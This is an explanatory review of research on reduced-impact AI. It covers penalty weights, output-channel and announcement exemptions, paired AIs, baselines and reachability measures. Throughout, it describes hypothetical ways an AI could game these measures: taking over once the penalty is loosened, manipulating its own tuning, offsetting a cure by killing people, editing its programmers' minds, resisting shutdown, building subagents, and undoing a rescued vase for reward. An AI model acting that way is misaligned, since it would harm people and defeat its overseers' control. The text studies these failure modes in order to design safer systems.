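The AI does nothing until μ falls to about 1.67, and below that it takes over. The modest plan beats doing nothing only when μ drops below 1.25, and by then the takeover already scores 0.25. So the modest plan is never the best option, however slowly the designers lower μ.

As μ falls, the first plan to beat doing nothing is always the one with the highest ratio of *u* to *R*. Here that is the takeover, which gives 1.67 units of utility per unit of impact, against 1.25 for the useful plan. Gradual tuning can therefore work only if the impact measure gives disasters a high impact relative to their utility, and a disaster with somewhat more impact than the useful plan may still have the higher ratio.

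In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020), TurnTrout (the AI safety researcher Alex Turner) works out how much more impact catastrophes must have than reasonable plans to give designers a safety margin. Suppose that *u* runs from 0 to 1, that every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and that the best and worst reasonable plans differ in utility by at least 0.3. The safety margin is then 10 × 0.3 = 3. Once μ, the weight on the impact penalty, is low enough for the AI to choose a reasonable plan, the designers could still divide it by almost three before any catastrophe became the best option.

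This margin is relative, so it doesn't tell the designers where to begin. TurnTrout suggests starting with an allowance roughly equal to the impact of making one paperclip, and increasing it by that amount each time. The result also assumes a measure that gives catastrophes ten times the impact of useful plans. Still, it replaces the vague hope that the penalty is "probably severe enough" with a specific claim that people can argue about.

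Another option is a fixed cap on impact, with no penalty below it. In the example, a cap of 0.5 would make the AI choose the modest plan, which no value of μ can do. TurnTrout proves that, in general, a suitable cap can select any plan that a penalty weight can, but the reverse isn't true. TurnTrout still mostly prefers the penalty weight, because it tends to delay catastrophes for longer as the designers relax the limit. A cap also gives the AI no reason to keep its impact below the limit, so it would use its whole allowance for a tiny gain in *u*.

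The AI might also exploit the tuning process. A reader of *Reduced impact AI* suggested that the AI could refuse to act so that the designers would keep lowering the weight in later versions until it was too low to restrain them. Armstrong thought he could prevent this with a technique that stops an AI from bargaining with other versions of itself.

### Exempting the message

Armstrong and Levinstein's alternative is to leave the penalty high and make an exception for the specific good that people want from the AI. People can do this because they often know quite precisely what that good is, even though they can't list all the harm they want the AI to avoid.

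The simplest exception is an output channel, such as a wire that carries the AI's message. If O is the message, the coarse-grained penalty becomes

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

As before, X means that the AI is on, and V_w is the list of values that the chosen variables take in world *w*. The only change is that both probabilities are now conditional on the message O having come down the wire. Suppose one variable is whether a billion people are alive in fifty years. Without the exception, an AI that provides the laser coordinates raises the probability from near 0 to near 1. With the exception, both of the worlds being compared received the correct coordinates and destroyed the comet, so the probability is close to 1 in each. If the AI also escaped and began reorganising the planet, the two worlds would differ and the penalty would apply in full.

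For the comparison to work, the same message must be able to appear when the AI is off. *Reduced impact AI* proposes connecting the wire to an excited, noisy gas, whose random fluctuations type out a message if the AI never starts. If the coordinates take up 40 binary digits, the gas has about one chance in a trillion of typing them correctly. These low odds don't matter, because the calculation only covers what the world would be like if it did.

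Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, found a mistake in this. Someone who saw a perfect set of coordinates, and knew that the start signal had failed, wouldn't conclude that the gas had typed them by luck. They would more likely suspect that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had switched the AI on. The supposed world without the AI would then contain the AI after all, along with anything else it had done. Armstrong therefore replaced O on that side of the comparison with Õ, which stands for the same message but specifies that the gas produced it. In the version that looks for traces of the AI in a slice of the future S, given background knowledge B, the ratio becomes

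P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, Õ, B)

One reader thought that this still left too much room for strange explanations. The gas has about one chance in 10²⁴¹ of typing a particular 100-byte message, so it is more plausible that aliens steered the gas as a prank, or that the whole scene is a simulation. An AI that reasoned from such a hypothesis might minimise its impact on a world very unlike the real one. The reader suggested keeping messages extremely short, if necessary by splitting a question into many questions with one-digit answers.

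Even if the comparison works perfectly, it puts no limit on what the message says. Armstrong and Levinstein call this method an "unsafe output channel" for that reason. A message that persuades its readers to hand over a government would incur no penalty, because the comparison world would have received the same message from the gas. The method blocks every other route by which the AI could affect the world, so people only have to guard against the message. For the comet, they might accept only two numbers. Even then, one reader suggested, the AI could aim the laser so that what was left of the comet hit a city. Armstrong replied that an AI trying to save everyone would have no reason to do this, but then the message's safety depends on the AI's goal, which is what reduced impact was meant to avoid.

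Another reader asked how this was better than locking an ordinary AI in a box with one wire leading out. Armstrong admitted that for the moment there was little difference. A third reader pointed out one advantage, which is that greater intelligence would help an AI with this penalty avoid effects outside the channel, whereas it would help a boxed AI escape. Armstrong also considered applying a smaller penalty to effects that pass through the message, so that the AI could influence the world this way but would still be penalized for it.

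### Exempting success

Armstrong and Levinstein's next idea is to make the exception depend on whether the message turned out to be good. They first put another source of messages in the box, which could be a person, a chatbot or a random selection of messages from the internet. This source could produce a sensible message if the AI stayed off, so a sensible message would no longer reveal that the AI was on. By itself this isn't much use, because an AI designed to leave the world unchanged would imitate the other source.

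They therefore add an announcement. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock later outperforms all the others, the owners announce that it did. Call this announcement A. The penalty compares the world in which the AI is on and A happens with the world in which the AI is off and A happens:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, A) − P(V_w | ¬X, A)|

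Without the AI, the chance of A is 1 in 1,000. With good advice, it might be 9 in 10. The penalty doesn't count this 900-fold increase, because both sides of the comparison assume that A happened. It does apply to *how* the AI brings A about. When a random pick wins, the other 999 companies have an ordinary year. If the AI made its own pick win by sabotaging them, the two worlds would differ and the penalty would apply. Armstrong and Levinstein call a reduced-impact AI of this kind a "probability pump", because it raises the chance of an outcome that people might have reached anyway.

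Telling an AI to make A happen would be very dangerous, since it could get the announcement by threatening the owners or faking the stock prices. Here A has a more limited role. The AI has to keep the actual world close to a world without the AI, where an announcement that the stock did best is good evidence that it did. So the designers need only a sign of success that is reliable when no superintelligence is interfering, not a precise definition of success.

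The drawback is that success must be reasonably likely without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein want P(A | ¬X) not to be too low, so that a world with the desired outcome A and no AI is not unusual. A winning stock pick meets this condition, but a cure that no researcher has been able to find may not.

The formula also only covers futures in which the announcement happens, so it can miss a dangerous plan. Suppose an AI's plan leads to a takeover 99% of the time, and otherwise leaves an ordinary world where its pick wins by luck. The announcement only happens in the ordinary world, so the measured impact is close to zero. The designers would need a second comparison, for futures without the announcement, to catch this.

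### Two AIs that each ignore the other

Armstrong felt that the output channel was a bit of a cheat. His *High impact from low impact* (2015) describes how two AIs that each count as having a small impact could together have a large one. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, an asteroid is approaching, and a laser needs an x-coordinate from an AI named Alice and a y-coordinate from an AI named Bob to hit it. Alice's goal only concerns worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds, Alice must output the correct x-coordinate and have little impact. Bob has the same goal with the roles reversed.

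If Bob is off, the y-coordinate will almost certainly be wrong and the laser will miss. A correct x-coordinate then changes very little, so Alice outputs it. Bob outputs the correct y-coordinate for the same reason. In fact both AIs are on, and the laser destroys the asteroid.

A reader objected that Alice would have to allow for people getting the right y-coordinate some other way. That is true, but her penalty can still be small. Suppose each coordinate has a thousand possible values, and is chosen at random if the AI that would provide it is missing. With neither AI, the laser has a one in a million chance of hitting the asteroid. If Alice alone provides the correct value, the chance rises to one in a thousand, so *R* is about 0.001. With a μ of 10, her penalty is about 0.01. If a single AI provided both coordinates, the chance would rise almost to 1, and its penalty would be about 10.

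The scheme doesn't require Alice to have false beliefs, though some readers objected that it amounted to tricking a superintelligence, which would see through it. Alice can be almost certain that Bob is on and still output the correct coordinate, because its utility function gives no weight to what happens in that case. Similarly, someone choosing fire insurance compares policies by what they would pay after a fire, even though she doesn't expect one.

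The same approach can work for a question that doesn't naturally divide in two. Suppose people want to answer a yes-or-no question. They choose a second, unimportant yes-or-no question that only an AI can solve and whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Alice reports whether the two answers match, and Bob reports the answer to the second question. People learn nothing about the first question from either report alone, but they can work out its answer from both.

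A more serious problem is that Alice plans for a world that the asteroid is about to hit. That world is a poor standard for judging harm, because so little that anyone does there has lasting consequences. One reader imagined Alice starting a Ponzi scheme to buy computers, and selling only to people who wouldn't want their money back before the asteroid hit. If Bob were off, the asteroid would arrive before anyone noticed the loss, so the fraud would hardly count as harm. But Bob is on, so the asteroid never arrives and the investors are ruined.

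Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether the asteroid case needed this machinery. In a comment on Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, she pointed out that if people have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they could give the problem to a safe AI that only does mathematics. If they don't, and the AI must work out the physics itself, the "correct" x-coordinate might be dangerous, because it could affect the world through a mechanism nobody intended. A reply on another copy of *Paper on reduced impact ideas* said the asteroid is only an illustration of how two AIs that don't coordinate can each minimise impact and still achieve something together.

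The reply deals with the first half of Kosoy's objection but not the second. Alice's penalty covers Alice's own coordinate, which is an improvement on the output channel, but it counts only effects that would occur with Bob off. If an unforeseen danger required both coordinates, neither AI would have a reason to avoid it.

The scheme also depends on the AIs not seeing each other. Suppose Alice and Bob are robots that have to walk to the laser and aim it by hand. If Alice meets Bob on the way, it must keep acting as if Bob were off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect Alice to invent complicated explanations for what it sees, which would make its behavior unpredictable.

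Armstrong's *The president didn't die* (2015) describes an AI that must assume the president has died when he is alive. The AI concludes that a conspiracy is hiding the death. Each time it investigates and finds nothing, it decides the conspiracy is even more powerful, and given strong enough evidence that he is alive, it starts to doubt the laws of physics. Dewey suggested letting the AI form accurate beliefs and changing only this one fact whenever it makes a prediction. But if the president's death would have led to a nuclear war that destroyed Paris, the AI would walk through the intact city, notice an army barracks, and start digging in the imaginary rubble to see what was left of the barracks.

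### Extending a safe concept to new situations

To let the AIs move around, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that Alice should learn general concepts of low impact by considering worlds in which Bob is off. These might include "don't take over the world" and "don't fill the universe with self-replicating probes". Alice would then use these concepts to program a second machine, which would go out, meet Bob's machine, and aim the laser. They hope the concepts would still apply when Bob is on.

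The machine might learn to avoid aiming the laser correctly, since doing so has a large impact when Bob is on. Armstrong and Levinstein think they could deal with this, perhaps by making an exception for an announcement that the asteroid had missed. They are more worried about concepts such as "if Bob is off, nothing happens, and if Bob is on, a nuclear war starts". In every world that Alice considers, this describes low impact exactly as well as "nothing happens" does. It leads to a different result only in the situation that the machine will actually face.

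This is a version of a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, though the two predict different colors for emeralds first seen after that date.

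Armstrong's *Green emeralds, grue diamonds* (2015) explains why it is harder than it seems to reject grue as an artificial concept made by joining two others. With a matching concept, "bleen", for things that are blue before the date and green after it, green can be defined as grue before the date and bleen after it. Each pair looks artificial when defined in terms of the other. A messy definition also doesn't always make a concept useless. Energy combines terms for an object's height, speed, temperature and composition, and physicists need it.

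Armstrong concluded that a concept is natural only in relation to a particular world. People can usually learn an object's colour without knowing the time, and the time without knowing the colour, but they can't tell whether something currently counts as grue without knowing both. His *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015) turns this into a test. Let Y mean that Bob is on, let Z be the event that the concept describes, and let E be the evidence that the AI might see. The AI should choose concepts that minimise

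Variance of log[ P(Y and Z | E) × P(¬Y and ¬Z | E) / ( P(Y and ¬Z | E) × P(¬Y and Z | E) ) ]

The fraction measures how closely Y and Z are connected, and equals 1 if they are independent. For an ordinary concept such as "a nuclear war starts", the fraction stays fairly steady, because evidence about the war and evidence about Bob usually arrive separately. For "war if Bob is on, peace if Bob is off", it varies widely. Seeing peace pushes the fraction towards zero, because the concept then holds only if Bob is off, while seeing war makes it enormous, because the concept then holds only if Bob is on.

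Armstrong added a second rule that switching Bob on must not change the probability of any of the chosen events by more than a factor of 100. Aiming the laser would reduce the chance of an asteroid impact by a factor of about ten, so this rule would allow it.

A reader then proposed a way around the test. Alice's machine could build another program from a fixed piece of code, and that code could start a war only if Bob was on. The event "the machine built a program with this code" doesn't mention Bob. Armstrong answered that the test would still exclude it, because a later war would be evidence that the machine had built the program only if Bob was on. But the reader pointed out that the test would then exclude the useful task too, because the destruction of the asteroid is evidence that Alice's machine gave the correct coordinate only if Bob was on.

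In this exchange, Armstrong wrote that the problem "might be the fatal flaw". He accepted that the test couldn't use the laser hitting the asteroid, and relied instead on the limit on changes in probability. He admitted that a factor of 100 was far too generous for something like nuclear war, and suggested a limit of two instead, with an exemption for the announcement that the asteroid had missed.

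Armstrong had already noticed a further weakness that would affect even a test that worked. What counts as natural depends on what evidence is easy to get, and a powerful AI could change that. For example, it could smash the clocks, hide everything in boxes, and install detectors that reported only whether an object was currently bleen. The asteroid proposal tries to prevent this by defining the evidence through an imaginary sample of the world taken when the AIs start, before they can interfere.

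Armstrong later studied the general problem separately from reduced impact. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, discusses how an AI could sensibly extend a concept such as mass when it learns about special relativity, or decide whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

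## What should the AI's effects be compared with?

All of Armstrong's designs penalise differences between the world the AI produces and a world in which it never ran. The AI can keep those differences small by doing very little, or by acting and then pushing the world back towards the course it would otherwise have taken, which might require a great deal of power. The baseline therefore creates its own incentives, some of which could be worse than ordinary side effects.

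### Hurricanes, sneezes and break-ups

Yudkowsky raised this problem in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He predicted that the AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects, the large and unpredictable consequences that tiny disturbances have in chaotic systems such as the weather. In his example, someone asks an AI whether a computer program ever halts, and it answers "yes". Seeing the word makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

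Christiano replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that a sneeze hardly changes what anyone should believe about hurricanes. He imagined that a hurricane happens if an odd number of a million small events occur. Changing any one event changes the outcome, but someone who is unsure about the others learns almost nothing about the hurricane from that event. Suppose there are only 10,000 other events and the AI is 99.9% sure of each. Its small doubts add up, so the sneeze changes its estimate of the chance of a hurricane by only about two in a billion.

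I think this is a good answer to the sneeze example, but another reader suggested a case that involves no chaos. Suppose that showing that the program halts amounts to proving a theorem, and that the theorem is a missing step towards a new source of energy. An AI might foresee this, and also that people would infer from a refusal to answer that the question was important. Yudkowsky liked this example and added his own, in which the answer predictably causes a researcher to break up with a partner and the AI goes to great lengths to reunite them. Christiano's argument doesn't help here, because the AI can predict these effects.

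Christiano responded with a narrower version, in which the penalty covers only effects outside a sealed box during the next hour. The operators destroy everything in the box except the answer, which they read after the hour ends. The break-up then happens too late to count, so the AI has no reason to prevent it. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure added anything, since an AI that cared only about the next hour and could output only a few bits might be just as safe. Christiano described his proposal as a formal version of "stay in the box". He had wanted to show that butterfly effects were not the obstacle, and he too doubted that Armstrong's more general version was possible.

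His other point was that the AI can always do nothing. In the 2012 design, the penalty for doing nothing is exactly zero, because the baseline is a world where a random event has erased the AI's output, and people can't distinguish an erased output from a blank one. In the later designs, the baseline is a world where the AI never started. A silent AI still uses electricity and gives off heat, so the penalty is only approximately zero.

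If the AI always has an option with no penalty, such as staying silent, the penalty never forces it into drastic action, but it might still prefer drastic action. Suppose that answering a question is worth 0.9 and has predictable effects with a penalty of 2. Answering scores −1.1 and silence scores 0, so the AI stays silent. But if it could answer and then use nanotechnology to reduce the final penalty to 0.1, that plan would score 0.8, which is better than silence. Whether the AI would prefer this plan depends on whether the measure also counts the clean-up.

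Armstrong's solution was to penalise the largest deviation at any moment rather than the deviation at the end. If taking over the world with nanotechnology creates a penalty of 5 on the day it happens, the plan scores −4.1 no matter how well the AI reverses the effects afterwards. He also wanted the penalty to cover many variables that are hard to steer, such as the stock market's volatility as well as its level. An AI able to trace its effects on all of them would do nothing, because the penalty for any useful action would outweigh the benefit.

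This deals with Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario fairly well, provided that the takeover affects the variables. But once the AI has caused one large deviation, it can cause others up to the same size without further penalty.

The same issue arises for the AI that acts without restraint for forty-nine years and cleans up in the fiftieth. Armstrong also suggested, in reply to the reader of *Reduced impact AI* who raised this possibility, that the imaginary investigator's data could be more precise the farther from Earth they come from. Data from nearby have to be noisy enough to hide the harmless traces of an AI working in a room, but data from far away need less noise. The AI could put mirrors around the solar system to catch the light from its takeover, but it would then have to hide the mirrors.

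The reader also described a subtler strategy, in which the AI leaves the world looking normal but slightly changes the chances of future AI projects. He suggested a second check ten years later, since a bias would be unlikely to go undetected in both checks and still have drastic effects. Armstrong liked this idea.

### Offsetting, chaos and stasis

Yudkowsky later described three ways a low-impact AI might go wrong even with a workable measure of the distance between two outcomes.

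One problem is *offsetting*, in which the AI undoes effects that people wanted. If it cures cancer, fewer people die each year than in the baseline world. An AI penalized for changing the death rate could lower its penalty by killing enough people to bring the rate back up. Designers might exempt everything that follows from the cure, but the exemption would also cover a cure that replicated itself and consumed the biosphere.

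The AI may also stop limiting its effects on chaotic systems. Suppose the measure adds up how far every atom ends up from where it would have been. Almost any action eventually rearranges the whole atmosphere, so the AI gets roughly the same penalty whatever it does. It could then redirect a hurricane to serve its goal with little added penalty. This could be hard to catch in testing, because a weak AI would model only a few direct effects and would appear careful. By the time it discovered that all its actions affect everything, it might be too clever for people to shut down.

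Because Armstrong's rule is to make both forecasts before subtracting them, an accidental disturbance barely changes the forecast for any city. Steering a hurricane towards one city, however, might raise that city's risk of being hit from 1% to 95%, which the measure would count. Yudkowsky worried that such a rule would permit an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. If the poison will kill 1,000 people out of 100 million, each person's risk rises by only one in 100,000, but the total number of deaths is almost certain to rise. The measure would therefore catch the poisoning if its variables included total deaths, but could miss it if they covered only individuals.

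Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who has done much of the later work on baselines, told AXRP (2021) that she didn't know how an impact measure should treat butterfly effects. If the measure ignores them, an agent may deliberately use them to achieve its goals. If the measure penalises them, the agent may acquire other strange incentives. She tentatively suggested making agents easier for people to understand. For example, an AI that served a voter apricots to swing an election would have trouble giving an understandable reason for doing so.

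The remaining problem is *stasis*, in which the AI acts to keep the world from changing. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that edits its programmers' minds so that they do what they would have done if it had stayed idle. He also imagined one that spreads across the galaxies to keep everything there on its default path. An AI that expects to be given several tasks might build a weather-control system during the first one so that its later actions disturb the weather less.

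### Three baselines

DeepMind researchers have since tested simple versions of some of these failures. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide an impact penalty into a baseline and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. At each step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − λ × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, s′ is the baseline state, *d* is the measured deviation, and λ is the penalty weight. The measures they tested, which include relative reachability and attainable utility (the measure used in AUP), depend on what the agent could still reach or achieve.

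They compared three baselines. Suppose a robot takes one action a minute and has been working for ten minutes:

- The **starting state** is the world as it was when the robot began.
- **Inaction from the start** is the world as it would be now if the robot had done nothing for all ten minutes.
- **Stepwise inaction** is the world as it would be now if the robot had acted as it did for nine minutes and then done nothing in the tenth.

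Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a form of inaction from the start, except that their AI never switches on.

### A dish of sushi

In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt.

When the baseline was the starting state, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility removed a dish of sushi before a person could eat it. Eating the sushi leaves fewer possibilities than there were at the start, and the penalty treats this loss as if the agent had caused it. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*. Agents using either inaction baseline didn't interfere, because the person also eats the sushi in a world where the agent does nothing.

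A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, avoided interference even when the baseline was the starting state, but only by an accident of the test. The agent could never get back to the exact starting arrangement, so it received the maximum penalty whatever it did and had no reason to touch the sushi.

Interference could also be much more serious. Krakovna warned on AXRP that an agent might seize control of its surroundings to keep them stable and stop people from using up options. This is close to Yudkowsky's stasis problem and is a strong reason to reject the starting state as a baseline wherever people or nature also change things.

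Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned interference into a formal condition. They take away the task reward, so that the agent receives only the extra reward designed to limit its impact. If W is the total an agent can then expect from the starting state s₀, there is an incentive to interfere when some policy π does better than the default policy π′:

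W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

An agent with no task should have no reason to do anything except the default. Their method rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, but only tasks it could also have completed after doing nothing. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, where chance plays no part. In the sushi test, the agent interfered in every episode without this comparison and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the comparison reduced interference from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05.

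The proof doesn't extend to environments with chance events. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will come in and eat the sushi. The agent should leave the sushi alone whether or not the person comes, so its effects have to be compared with what would have happened on that occasion, rather than with an average. By default, the sushi has a 90% chance of surviving. An agent could save it whenever the person comes, destroy it one time in nine when nobody does, and still keep the chance at 90%. A measure based only on whether the sushi survived would show no impact.

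Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the same random numbers in both versions of the simulation, so that the same person arrives in each. This works in a simulation, but nobody can rerun the real world with the same random events.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

Inaction from the start has a different weakness. In another of the 2018 tests, a vase will fall off the end of a conveyor belt and break unless the agent removes it, which earns the agent 50 points. An agent without an impact penalty almost always saved the vase, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour.

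When the baseline was inaction from the start, many of the penalties led the agent to take the vase off the belt, collect its points, and put the vase back on to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a continuing deviation from the baseline. Suppose the penalty for this deviation is 0.1 points per step and fifteen steps remain. The agent would lose 1.5 points by leaving the vase intact, and it has already earned everything it can get for saving it. Even a tiny penalty can therefore make destroying the vase worthwhile.

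Some penalties avoided this problem. If the measure counts only losses that the agent can never reverse, moving the vase incurs no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset. Offsetting appeared when the measure also counted gains, or treated a state as less available because it took longer to reach.

The stepwise inaction baseline prevented offsetting with every measure tested. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the new baseline includes an intact vase. The starting-state baseline also prevented offsetting in this test, but only because the vase was intact at the start.

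### An open door

Stepwise inaction performed well in both tests, but it can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the baseline also contains a broken vase and the agent receives no penalty.

The usual remedy is to forecast what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, and to compare this with the same forecast from the baseline state. The 2018 paper gives each state a value that includes its future:

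RV(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵏ V(s_k)

Here s_k is the state after *k* further steps of inaction, V is its value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Suppose V is 1 while a vase is intact and 0 once it breaks, and γ is 0.9. A vase that will stay safe has an RV of 1. If the agent puts it on a belt and it will break in two steps, its RV drops to 0.19, so the deviation is 0.81. If it will break in twenty steps, the deviation is only 0.12, so slow disasters still count, but for less.

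With the forecast, the agent receives a penalty for setting up a disaster but has no reason to prevent the disaster afterwards. The 2020 paper illustrates this with an agent that has to go to a shop. It opens the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the forecast damage as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the open door and the broken vase are part of the default. Closing the door wouldn't cancel the penalty, and under some measures it would increase the penalty, because it changes what would otherwise happen.

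Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives a more alarming version in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A self-driving car has to speed up to reach its destination, and will then keep moving at a constant speed unless it brakes. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The penalty for the forecast collision applies when the car accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian if it does nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to brake and may even discourage braking. A baseline of inaction from the start compares the collision with what would have happened if the car had never moved, and so favours stopping.

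"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. When an AI is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Stepwise inaction would therefore not penalize the AI for spilling a passenger's coffee, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. The 2018 paper suggests following the road as a better default, but someone would have to define such a default for every kind of task.

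### When undoing is good

These examples led Krakovna to change her mind about stepwise inaction, which she had originally preferred. Its advantage was that it removed the incentive to offset, but closing the door and braking for the pedestrian are also forms of offsetting, because they undo effects of the agent's earlier actions. People want an agent to undo effects that were only a means to its goal and keep those that were the point of the task. Stepwise inaction doesn't distinguish between the two, so it discourages undoing either kind, or at best gives the agent no reason to.

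Krakovna now recommends comparing the AI's effects with inaction from the start and using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. In the vase test, the agent would earn a point at every step while the vase was intact, instead of 50 points for removing it once, so it would stop earning points if it broke the vase. The original reward had already proved faulty in an early version of the test, where the agent repeatedly put the vase back and removed it to collect more points. Krakovna then arranged the belt so that the agent couldn't catch the vase a second time.

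If designers can't write such a reward, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. The rescued vase would then become part of the new baseline, while a door opened on the way to the shop would not. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real successes. The agent would also need forecasts at each restart, because otherwise the penalty would miss the delayed effects of everything it had done before.

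Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubted that the reward could do this for ambitious tasks. People want a cancer cure because of everything that follows from it, including longer lives and what patients do with them. Krakovna agreed that listing all these consequences would be difficult and said she had no good answer.

I think Filan's objection is serious. A reward for keeping the treated patients healthy would stop an AI from killing them to restore the death rate, but not from killing other people. To prevent that, the designers would have to specify which consequences of the cure they wanted to keep, and the impact penalty was supposed to make most of that work unnecessary.

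Inaction from the start also becomes a less meaningful baseline the longer an agent operates. After ten years, a household robot would compare the present with a world in which it had done nothing for a decade. It would also need to know how much time had passed, whereas stepwise inaction needs only the previous state. Krakovna proposes picking one moment at random from the imagined history of inaction, or calculating a single penalty at the start, but neither makes a comparison with ten years of inaction more relevant.

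A reader of Krakovna's post suggested judging both the agent's action and inaction by how much they would change the *current* state. Killing a pedestrian would then count as a bigger change than braking. Turner replied that this would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. An agent that could keep running would count letting people switch it off as a huge change.

The same reader also asked why the baseline shouldn't describe what *ought* to happen, given that some defaults are terrible. Vika answered that the baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. Specifying what ought to happen would usually require people to supply information about each environment, which impact measures are generally designed to avoid.

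### Giving up options to avoid a penalty

In July 2020 Armstrong found another problem. All three baselines can make an agent *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it would give something up now to restrict its own later choices. This is usually a defect, because someone could exploit the agent by charging it for restrictions that bring it no real benefit.

His example is a robot that earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button. Its impact penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red button, which earns no reward. The direct route to the blue button is eight squares long but passes close to the red one, while a detour that stays further away is forty-six squares long.

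Suppose that being able to reach the red button in *n* steps has a value of 0.9ⁿ, and that the robot starts seven steps away, which gives a value of 0.48. Under inaction from the start, the comparison robot never moves, so its value stays at 0.48. When the real robot is three steps from the red button, its value is 0.73, and it receives a penalty for the difference of 0.25. But if it could first disable some of its movements, so that reaching the red button would still take seven steps, the difference would disappear and it could take the direct route without a penalty. The robot was never going to press the red button, so it would be giving up an option it would never have used, just to lower its penalty.

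Armstrong explained in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) that the inconsistency arises when the penalty depends on the best the agent *could* do, because the agent can then change the penalty by disabling one of its own actions. If the penalty depends only on facts such as air pressure or share prices, it works like an ordinary reward, and the agent gains nothing by restricting itself. This favours Armstrong's older measures over the newer ones based on the agent's options.

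However, he called such an agent only "kinda" time-consistent. The robot might not remove the action "go south", but it could put itself in a state where trying to go south has no effect, which in practice would restrict it in the same way. One reader pointed out that the trick would fail if something outside the agent calculated the penalty as though the agent could still make every move.

An agent could also exploit the baseline by building a subagent. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that building a subagent defeats every impact measure that uses a stepwise inaction baseline, but makes no difference when the baseline is inaction from the start and the measure doesn't refer to the agent itself.

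The table compares the three baselines, assuming a penalty based on the agent's options and, for stepwise inaction, forecasts of delayed effects.

| Baseline | Someone is about to eat the sushi | The agent has saved the vase | The agent has left a door open | Might the agent restrict itself to lower the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Keeps the vase safe | Has a reason to close it | Yes |
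| Inaction from the start | Leaves the sushi alone | May put the vase back to break | Has a reason to close it | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Has no reason to close it | Yes |

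## Is it better to preserve options than to preserve the state of the world?

After choosing a baseline, designers must still decide how to measure the AI's distance from it. Armstrong's coarse graining compares facts about the world, such as air pressure and share prices, but this doesn't distinguish changes that are easy to undo from permanent ones. A robot that carries a vase to another room may move its atoms further than a robot that smashes it. The important difference is that nobody can put flowers in the smashed vase. From 2018 onward, several researchers built impact measures on this difference, penalising agents for changing what they could still do rather than for changing the world as such.

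*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives a practical reason to preserve options. Designers rarely write the right reward at the first attempt, so they watch what the agent does and then correct it. A correction the next day is enough if a factory robot goes to the wrong place, but it comes too late if the robot breaks an expensive machine or injures a worker. A broken machine gets in the way of every goal that needs the machine, and the goal the designers intended may well be one of these. An agent that keeps many different goals achievable will therefore often keep the right one achievable, even if nobody has yet specified it.

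### Counting what an agent can still reach

The simplest version of this idea asks whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, define how reachable a state *y* is from a state *x* as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps that the policy π takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With a γ of 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching *y*, no matter how many steps it takes. An agent could receive a penalty of 1 − R for making the baseline hard to reach.

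This penalty fails when a task requires an irreversible action, because it then gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage. For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which the agent cannot put back together, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 when the first egg breaks. Krakovna and colleagues point out that setting the kitchen on fire would result in the same penalty.

*Relative reachability* fixes this by looking at every state instead of only the baseline. It is the average amount by which the agent has made states harder to reach:

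d(s; s′) = (1/n) × Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

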